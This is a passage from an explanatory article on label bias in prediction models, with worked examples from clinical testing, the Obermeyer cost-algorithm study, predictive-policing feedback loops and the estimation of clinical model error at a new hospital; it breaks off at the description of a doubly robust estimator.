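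Among matched patients in Boston, doctors ordered blood cultures, which help diagnose serious infections, for 10.3% of white patients and 9.5% of Black patients. They ordered troponin tests, which help detect heart damage, for 17.2% of white patients and 19.3% of Black patients. The results in Michigan were similar. Labelling untested patients as healthy could therefore make Black patients look less prone to infection and white patients less prone to heart damage. These differences are small, and the records don't show which untested patients were ill, so the size of the resulting error is unknown.

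Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a correction that alternates between estimating the missing labels and retraining the model:

1. Train a disease model on tested patients.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of a test from their inputs and group.
3. Keep the real labels of tested patients, and give each untested patient the disease model's predicted probability as a label.
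4. Retrain the disease model on all patients, lowering its predictions for untested patients who had a high chance of a test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

Step 4 treats the lack of a positive result as mild evidence of health if doctors usually test such patients, and as almost no evidence if they rarely do. In simulations, including one built from real intensive-care records, the method narrowed the gap between groups without lowering overall accuracy. But it assumes that the recorded inputs contain everything that predicts disease, and the ECG does not. In the earlier example, step 1 would learn a disease rate of 34% for the nearly normal ECG, and step 3 would apply that wrong rate to 860 untested patients. Step 4 would do little to correct the error, because only 14% of patients with that ECG were tested.

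### Using the known rate of disease

Public health statistics can provide some of the missing information. If a hospital knows how common a disease is in the whole population and how many cases it found among tested patients, it can work out how many cases remain among the untested.

*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) applies this idea to breast cancer. It uses UK Biobank records of 54,746 women who were 45 or younger at the start of a ten-year period. About 51% had a mammogram during that time, and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. National statistics suggest an overall rate of 2%, so the rate among untested women should be about (2% − 0.51 × 3%) / 0.49, or 1%.

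This gives only an average, so the researchers also modelled how disease and testing depend on each woman's characteristics:

r = β · X + Z

P(Y = 1) = σ(r)

P(S = 1) = σ(α × r + δ · X)

Here r is a risk score and σ converts a score into a probability. Z stands for unrecorded risk factors, such as a lump the doctor can feel. Z affects both disease and testing, so the model allows for testing decisions that depend on unrecorded information. The number α controls how strongly testing depends on risk, and δ captures other reasons for a test, such as a screening policy based on age.

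Many combinations of these quantities could fit the same records, so the researchers imposed two constraints. The prevalence constraint requires the average predicted risk to match the known disease rate. The expertise constraint sets some parts of δ to zero. For example, the researchers assumed that height affects a woman's chance of a mammogram only through her risk of cancer.

The United Kingdom invites all women aged 50 to 70 for regular mammograms, so younger women who have one are unusual and often at higher risk. Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, contrary to medical evidence. Adding the constraint removed this false decline. In the longer version of *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023), training on tested women alone or weighting by each woman's recorded chance of a test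 produced the same decline. Labelling untested women as healthy avoided it but gave an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.63 for the constrained model.

Some untested women attended a follow-up visit after the ten years. Of those in the top fifth of predicted risk, 4.1% reported a new diagnosis of breast cancer, compared with 1.6% in the bottom fifth. The difference is encouraging, but the women who returned may differ from those who didn't, and a later diagnosis also depends on someone ordering a test. The researchers also compared the model's estimates of Z with family history, which they had kept out of the inputs. Among women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a mother or sister with breast cancer, compared with 7.5% of those with the lowest.

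The prevalence figure doesn't have to be exact, because results were similar when the researchers assumed 50% more or 50% fewer cases among untested women. But the model had only seven inputs, and its fitting method would be slow with data as detailed as an ECG.

Even so, knowing the overall disease rate could reveal the reversal in the two-ECG example. Of the 2,000 patients, 320 are ill, and tests found 272 of them, which leaves 48 cases among the untested. If all 48 had the nearly normal ECG, the disease rate for that ECG would be 9.5%. The rate for the abnormal ECG is at least 22.5%, because tests found 225 cases among its 1,000 patients. Patients with the abnormal ECG are therefore at higher risk overall, whatever symptoms led to testing. A rough estimate of the overall disease rate would be enough, because this conclusion holds for any rate below 22.5%. The overall rate doesn't establish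 which ECG carries more risk among untested patients, because all 48 cases could have had the same ECG, and it could be either one.

An emergency department may struggle to estimate even roughly how many cases it misses among untested patients. Cancer registries eventually count many tumours that an earlier test would have found, but a patient who goes home with unstable angina and recovers may never be counted.

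## Health costs used as a label for illness

A health insurer knows what it spent on every member last year. If someone saw no doctor, the correct entry is zero, so a model trained to predict spending can have complete and accurate labels. But many health systems use such predictions to find the sickest patients, and two equally ill people can have very different costs if one of them gets less care.

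American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex needs, offering dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to help decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools.

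### Equal scores but unequal health

The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

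The researchers used the hospital's medical records to measure health separately from cost. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

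The predictions of cost were about right for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Possible reasons for the lower total include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

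Comparing average costs would not have revealed this, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall. They averaged 1.9 active conditions and $8,442 a year, compared with 1.2 conditions and $7,540 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps at the 97th percentile to express the gap as a number of places in the programme. They replaced the white patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and continued until the next pair was equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This much-quoted figure shows how large the gap was, but not what a better model would do. The swaps used the health that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance, and never moved a sick white patient above the cutoff.

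### Predicting illness or avoidable costs

The researchers then trained three models, each with a different label, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows the characteristics of the patients each model scored in the top 3%.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
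| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label changed which patients ranked highest much more than it changed the models' accuracy. The patients ranked highest by the model trained on chronic conditions had almost as much avoidable cost as those ranked highest by the model trained on total cost, but the share who were Black was nearly twice as high.

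Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people the hospital enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each band.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

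### When records miss more cases in one group

The same problem can arise with yes-or-no labels. Let Y equal 1 if a patient needs extra care and Ỹ equal 1 if the records show that need. Suppose the records miss a share m_g of the true cases in group g, whatever the patient's inputs x, and never list a healthy person as ill. Then

P(Ỹ = 1 | x, g) = (1 − m_g) × P(Y = 1 | x, g)

Given enough data, a flexible model that can tell the groups apart learns the left-hand side. Among patients with a score of s, the true rate of need is therefore

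s / (1 − m_g)

If the records miss 10% of cases in Group A and 40% in Group B, a score of 18% means a true risk of 20% in A but 30% in B.

Suppose each group has 1,000 patients with the same range of true risks.

| Band | Patients in each group | True risk | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| Moderate | 100 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Low | 800 | 10% | 9% | 6% |

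A programme with 200 places would take everyone in A's high and moderate bands and nobody from B. It would turn away 100 people with a 50% risk while admitting 100 with a 40% risk.

Leaving group membership out of the inputs prevents this only if the other inputs don't reveal it. The hospital's algorithm did not use race, but its inputs included detailed past costs, which probably helped it predict which patients would cost less than equally sick patients.

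In an experiment reported in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers randomly marked 25% of one group's true cases as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the altered labels, and tested them on the correct ones. The easier it was to distinguish the groups in the images, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. When the groups were hard to distinguish, the mislabelled group mostly benefited from the other group's correct labels.

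### Why fairness tests on the recorded label pass

One common fairness test is calibration, which requires that among people with a given score, the outcome occurs at the predicted rate in every group. The model in the example passes. Of the Group B patients with a score of 30%, exactly 30% have a recorded need. Another 20% of these patients need care but have no record of it, so the test misses them.

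Another test compares selection rates and doesn't use the label. It also would not have indicated a problem at the hospital, because Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff but only 11.9% of the sample.

A third test compares recall, the share of true cases that a model selects. It would work in the example because the records miss cases at random within each group. The programme selects 53% of recorded cases in A and none in B, and it selects the same shares of all cases.

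The unrecorded cases are often people who rarely see a doctor. Their claims histories are short, so they tend to get low scores. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 true cases. The records show 90 in A, of which the model selects 45, and 60 in B, of which it selects 30. It selects none of the unrecorded cases. Recall is 50% in both groups according to the records, but true recall is 45% in A and 30% in B.

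Adjusting a model to pass a calibration test can even create the bias. If the model in the table couldn't tell the groups apart, it would give everyone in the high band a score of 37.5%, the average of 45% and 30%. This would rank the two groups correctly. But a calibration test would compare this score with the recorded rates of 45% in A and 30% in B, and the model would seem to exaggerate B's risk. A developer who corrected this would push B's patients down the list.

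*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this kind of misleading measurement the "biased ruler effect". In one experiment, models traced outlines in photographs of faces, and the researchers corrupted a growing share of one group's training labels. As that share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in accuracy measured on the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

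### What can reveal the error

More records of the same kind only make the model's estimate of the wrong rate more precise. Importance weighting doesn't help either, because it leaves the recorded rate in each band unchanged.

Adding training data from the affected group can do harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that underrepresenting a group in the training data had no clear effect on fairness by itself, while biased labels did. With even weak label bias, leaving the group out of training could be better. In the table, for example, a model trained only on Group A would give everyone in the high band, including Group B's patients, a score of 45%. It would therefore rank the groups correctly, but only because the inputs have the same relation to illness in both groups.

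A second measurement of the outcome that doesn't depend on how much care people receive can reveal the error. A health system could randomly select patients with a score of 18% from each group and examine them. If the groups' true risks were 20% and 30%, examining about 290 people per group would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training a new model would require far more people.

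The second measurement used at the hospital also depended partly on care. A patient's file shows a chronic condition only after a diagnosis and a laboratory result only after a test, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions for Black patients against 3.8 for white patients.

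Several methods try to work with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a way of choosing the least biased of several labels from a small sample. On the data from the cost study, the method needed 1,024 patients, or 3% of the total. But it requires data that already include a better label, as these did.

*KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit tool that is meant to determine whether a gap between groups comes from the labels or from the model, using columns that the auditor thinks are related to the problem. The researchers gave the tool the wrong columns in 48 simulated runs with a fault in the model. It missed the fault in every run, reporting no material disparity in 36 and attributing the gap to the labels in 12.

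If cost is the only label available, removing some inputs can reduce the damage. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. Whatever the size of the programme, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year.

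Developers can also choose a proxy that misses fewer people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts homelessness from the use of services such as shelters. This label misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The researchers counted any use over 12 months so the period always included winter, when homeless people there are most likely to go to a shelter. The same label would probably miss more people in a warmer city.

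### When cost is the right target

UnitedHealth Group, whose Impact Pro software the 2019 study examined, responded that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Government Technology. This was true, and for some purposes predicting cost is the right goal. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to know what its members will cost, including the effect of any barriers to care.

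Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for older people, uses predicted spending to decide how much to pay private health plans. If it paid the same amount for everyone, plans would lose money on sicker members and have a reason to avoid them. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, a policy brief from September 2025, warns that the formula learns from historical spending and can therefore perpetuate past disparities. If a group has received too little care, plans will receive less money to treat it. Past costs may predict future costs accurately and still be a poor guide to what Medicare should pay. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) reports research suggesting that changes to the formula could reduce these disparities without disrupting the payment system.

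The case for using cost to choose patients for care management is weaker. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programmes aim partly to save money. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that cared only about its budget. Much as with overclaimed credits in tax audits, the label accurately measures something close to what the institution wants, but an institution that uses it will select different people from those it would select if it measured its goal directly.

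None of the labels in the study measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, but some very ill patients may already have good care, and a nurse might do more for someone with fewer conditions and no regular doctor.

### Risk scores since the study

In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Researchers still build cost models to direct care, partly because about 5% of Americans account for about half of health spending. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to reduce disparities by predicting the costs of high-need patients more accurately. Better predictions could make payments fairer, but even perfect cost predictions would not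 remove the gap in health that the 2019 study found.

Under President Biden, the federal government explicitly banned discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care, but *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, a 2026 review of the law, describes the rules as in flux because of litigation and changes of administration. As the federal government narrows its requirements, Runquist (2026) urges hospital leaders to audit algorithms for bias before buying them, in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*.

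California has gone furthest in replacing cost as the target. Its Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) developed models for Medi-Cal, the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes. From January 1, 2027, health plans will have to use the resulting risk tiers to decide whom to contact first, according to DHCS's *About RSST*. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) explains that the models for adults and children predict adverse events, housing insecurity and failure to receive recommended care. The last is meant to find people who look low-risk because they use few services. In the data DHCS used to set the tiers, the models placed 10% of adults in the high-risk tier, and 7.9% of adults qualified because of predicted underuse.

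These labels still come from insurance claims, without clinical records. Claims can show that a child missed a routine check-up, but they can't show that an adult with undiagnosed diabetes is going without treatment. DHCS left people who also have Medicare out of the underuse models for a related reason. Medi-Cal's files don't include their Medicare claims, so they could appear to receive no care when they were receiving plenty.

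The main fairness test for the DHCS risk tiers checks whether recall in each group is within 20% of the state average. Since the test counts only outcomes in the claims, the tiers could pass for a group even if the records missed many of its sickest members. DHCS also had health plans compare the tiers of 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk members with the plans' own assessments, which is closer to a second measurement. If the sample matched the adult Medi-Cal population, about 15 of the 200 members would be Black, too few to show whether the tiers understate illness in that group.

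## Predictive policing: predictions that produce their own training data

When technicians inspect the addresses that an electricity-theft model ranks highest, their findings become training data for the next model. In predictive policing, this cycle can repeat daily. Software uses past crime records to predict where crime is most likely, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find are added to the records the software uses the next day. The cycle becomes a feedback loop if it increasingly concentrates the predictions on places that already ranked highest.

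*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) divides police records into reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol. Someone whose home is burgled can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. A drug deal has no obvious victim to report it, so it usually enters the records only if an officer sees it.

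Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries and 100 drug deals a month, and residents report 60 of the burglaries in each. The police send 40 patrols to District A and 10 to District B, and each patrol finds one drug deal. The records then list 100 crimes in A and 70 in B, a difference due entirely to where the police patrolled.

### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, is the best-known demonstration of the problem. It compares police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that doesn't rely on police data. Lum and Isaac combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's census data, to estimate the likely number of drug users in each small square of the map.

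The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard as in other areas. Most residents of those neighbourhoods are non-white and have low incomes.

Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. It adapts a model of earthquakes and aftershocks:

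Predicted crime rate in square n at time t = μ_n + sum of θω × e^(−ω(t − t_i)) over past crimes i in that square

Here μ_n is the square's background rate. Each past crime, at time t_i, adds a temporary increase, where θ sets its size and ω sets how quickly it fades. A new record therefore raises the prediction for its own square, regardless of why the officer was there.

The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across races.

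This result doesn't involve a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data for later days. The gap between predictions for targeted and other squares grew wider than in the original run.

The survey-based estimate places drug users at home, but some people use or sell drugs elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that the loop would occur even if the estimate were wrong. This is true, but the loop's strength depends on the assumed 20%. The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police department.

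### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues use an urn of coloured balls to explain how such a loop develops. Red balls represent crimes that patrols have discovered in District A, and black balls represent those in District B. Each day goes like this:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the city's only patrol to the district of that colour.
2. The patrol discovers a crime with probability λ_A if it is in A, or λ_B if it is in B.
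3. Put the ball back. If the patrol discovered a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

If there are n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the patrol goes to A with probability n_A / (n_A + n_B). Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, so only the discoveries matter, and

P(next discovery is in A) = n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

If the crime rates are equal, they cancel out, and this probability is A's current share of the balls. Suppose the records list six discoveries in A and four in B. The next discovery has a 60% chance of being in A, which would raise A's share to 7/11, and a 40% chance of being in B, which would lower A's share to 6/11. A's expected share after the next discovery is therefore (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6) / 11 = 60%, the same as its current share.

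So nothing pulls the share towards the correct figure of 50%. Each discovery also moves the share less as the records grow, so it settles wherever chance has taken it. The final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls:

- With one discovery in each district, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. There is a one in five chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.
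- With six in A and four in B, A's final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. There is a one in four chance that B ends up with most of the patrols.
- With 60 in A and 40 in B, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only 5 points.

A department with long records would therefore keep roughly the imbalance it started with, even if crime was equally common in both districts.

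### When one district has slightly more crime

Now suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so B would get 0.11 / 0.21 = 52.4% of patrols. The second column shows what happens instead, and the third shows the effect of their proposed correction.

| B's share of patrols | B's share of new discoveries | B's share after the correction |
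|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 70% | 72.0% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 52.4% |

Without the correction, B's share of new discoveries is always a little higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches 100%.

This can take a very long time. If the records start with 100 discoveries in each district and grow to 20,000 in total, B's share rises to only about 61% on average. It rises faster if the software discards old records, because new discoveries then make up more of the data. If each record has a 1% chance of being discarded each day, and there are enough patrols for random variation to average out, B's share rises from 50% to 90% in a little over six years.

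Larger differences in crime have a faster effect. Ensign and colleagues used the same rate of forgetting to simulate the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, where the estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

### Counting expected discoveries for less

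To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new ball only if the second one is the other colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, a discovery in A enters the records 10% of the time, and a discovery in B enters them 90% of the time. With s_A and s_B for the two shares of patrols,

P(new record in A) = s_A × λ_A × s_B

P(new record in B) = s_B × λ_B × s_A

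Suppose a department patrols districts A and B with probabilities s_A and s_B, and patrols there discover crime at rates λ_A and λ_B. If the department keeps a discovery from one district only with the probability of patrolling the other, new records arrive at rates s_A × s_B × λ_A from A and s_A × s_B × λ_B from B. Their ratio is λ_A to λ_B, however the department divides its patrols. The department could instead keep every discovery and weight each one by the inverse of the probability of a patrol in that district, as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator does with tax audits.

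Discarding records loses 82% of discoveries when patrols are split 90/10 between two districts with equal crime rates. Both versions of the correction also require every area to have some chance of being patrolled, so neither works if a department sends patrols only to the highest-scoring squares.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, choosing the district to patrol at random in proportion to the algorithm's predictions. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected predictions varied widely and didn't settle at the right share. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right share.

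### How reported crimes dampen the loop

Reported crimes add to a district's records even when no patrol goes there. In the example with 50 patrols, the department would use the totals of 100 and 70 crimes to send about 29 patrols to A and 21 to B the next month. The split would move closer to equal every month. If the department counted only drug deals, the split would stay at 40 and 10.

Ensign and colleagues give reported crimes a weight w in the records and discovered crimes a weight of 1 − w. They assume that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. The patrol shares settle when B's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

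s_B = λ_B × [(1 − w)s_B + w] / {λ_A × [(1 − w)s_A + w] + λ_B × [(1 − w)s_B + w]}

For the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, this gives:

| Weight of reported crimes | B's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that using reported crimes can't remove the error completely. But giving them even a modest weight removes most of it. If reported crimes and crimes discovered by police had equal weights, the busier of the two Oakland districts would get 59.9% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. This result relies on residents of both districts being equally likely to report a crime.

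### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol's founders argue that the loop in Oakland has little to do with how departments use their software. The company leaves out drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, add that most predictive policing systems use crimes reported mainly by the public. They analysed arrests from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, as they disclose.

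Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per recorded crime, analysts | Arrests per recorded crime, algorithm |
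|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose them, but recorded crime there rose by at least the same proportion. The racial mix of people arrested didn't differ significantly on those days, either in the boxes or across the divisions.

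The test in the boxes was not very sensitive. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. The division-wide arrest counts are much larger, but only 6% of arrests on the algorithm's days took place in its boxes, so even a big change there would barely affect the division-wide share.

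The trial gives reasonable evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests much more unequal than the analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show either was unbiased. It also doesn't test for a feedback loop, because the two methods alternated on the same streets for only 6 to 8 months. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, note that the trial didn't examine where patrols concentrate after long use.

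Patrols may also prevent crime, which would counteract a feedback loop by reducing reports from the places they visit. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021), Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that during a field experiment in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. The researchers who ran the experiment chose offences whose reporting depends less on police presence. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), they warn that loops remain possible with drug arrests.

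### When victims report at different rates

Records that exclude crimes discovered by police are still inaccurate if victims in some areas are less likely to call the police. Akpinar and colleagues studied this problem using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of victims who reported a crime ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

In Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime in the previous six months, but only 13% of them had reported it, so the police heard from about 2.3% of residents. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of those had reported it, so the police heard from about 3.6%. Usaquén had the higher crime rate but appeared safer in police records.

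The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these rates, trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes, and had it choose 50 hot spots a day, each one square kilometre. It chose only 20% of the correct number of hot spots in Usaquén and 26% too many in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported crimes, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be chosen as a hot spot. The simulated patrols added nothing to the records, so a feedback loop did not cause these errors.

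Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares. In a simple count, one report in Usaquén would become 1 / 0.13 = 7.7 crimes, while an equally dangerous square where nobody happened to report anything would still have none. Correcting this would require surveying hundreds of small squares to estimate a reporting rate for each.

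A US police department can't assume that its records either understate or overstate crime in poor or Black neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite figures showing that victims report 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. In one study they cite, assaults in which both people were Black had the highest reporting rate, 44%, compared with 25–33% for other combinations. Evidence that people in poorer neighbourhoods report less is inconsistent.

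### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Older hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest, can also produce feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of policing with these maps and with PredPol's algorithm, and loops developed under both. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven of eight scenarios, and in five it divided police most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods. The researchers warn that its bias grew faster and might be worse in the long run, although on one measure, the average share of police, a map based on the last month's crimes changed fastest.

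In some scenarios of the Baltimore simulation, the systems increasingly directed police to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. But the simulation treats recorded crime as all crime and uses a 40% reporting rate everywhere. It therefore tests how a feedback loop develops, but can't measure bias already in Baltimore's records.

Police in Baltimore began using predictive tools around 2018. In Britain, SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists predicting crime hot spots among current police trials and uses of AI.

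Some American systems now select drivers instead of places. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme, revealed by the Associated Press in 2025, that scans licence-plate records and flags vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the results of these stops become training data, they will contain nothing about drivers officers did not stop, much as court records lack outcomes for defendants whom judges detain.

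*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) checks the records themselves by comparing the timing and types of crime reported in each area with those in similar areas, and flagging areas that differ sharply. This method requires no victim survey, but a flag doesn't show whether any crime is missing from the records, or how much. Like the tax models that flag unusual amounts, it will miss errors shared by all the similar areas.

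## Clinical models moved to a new hospital: estimating error before deployment

Hospitals often use prediction models built from other hospitals' records. Before using one, a hospital needs to know how often the model will be wrong about its own patients. This combines two problems from earlier sections, because the new hospital's patients differ from the old hospital's, and the old hospital has outcomes only for patients whose doctors ordered a test.

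Ulichney and Coston developed a way to estimate a clinical model's error at a new hospital before it is deployed there. The method needs the model, the old hospital's records (including which patients were tested) and the model's inputs for the new hospital's patients, but no outcomes from the new hospital.

### Correcting one problem at a time

Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients, and the only recorded input is whether a patient is younger or older.

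| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the old hospital | 800 | 200 |
| Tested there | 400 | 50 |
| Model wrong among the tested | 40 (10%) | 15 (30%) |
| Patients at the new hospital | 500 | 500 |

The model is wrong about 55 of the 450 tested patients, or 12.2%. Correcting only for selective testing gives 14%, which is the right figure for the old hospital. Correcting only for the difference in patients between the two hospitals gives 16.7%, because this ignores that doctors tested younger patients at twice the rate of older ones. Correcting for both gives 20%, the average of the error rates for younger patients (10%) and older patients (30%).

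The 20% figure is right under the four assumptions from the opening section. Within each age group, the old hospital's choice of whom to test must be unrelated to the outcome, and risk must be the same at both hospitals. Both age groups must have had some chance of being tested at the old hospital, and neither can be very rare there. With real records, the assumptions apply to groups defined by all the recorded inputs instead of age alone.

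### Two expressions for the same error

Let μ(x) be the model's average loss among tested patients with inputs x, and let S equal 1 for a tested patient. Under the four assumptions, the error at the new hospital equals both of these:

Average of μ(X) over the new hospital's patients

Average of v(X) × S × loss over all the old hospital's patients, with v(x) = [p_dep(x) / p_src(x)] / P(S = 1 | x)

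The first expression averages the predicted loss over the new patients. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

The second method is importance weighting. Younger patients make up 50% of the new hospital's patients and 80% of the old one's, and half of the younger patients at the old hospital had a test, so their v is (0.5 / 0.8) / 0.5 = 1.25. For older patients, a quarter of whom had a test there, v is (0.5 / 0.2) / 0.25 = 10. The weighted errors add up to 40 × 1.25 + 15 × 10 = 200, which is again 20% of 1,000.

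With real records, an analyst has to estimate everything in these expressions. The first requires a model of the loss, and the second requires a model of who gets tested and a classifier that distinguishes the two hospitals' patients, like the one that separated inspected electricity customers from the rest. An error in any of these models can bias the expression that uses it.

### The doubly robust estimator

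Ulichney and Coston combine the two expressions:

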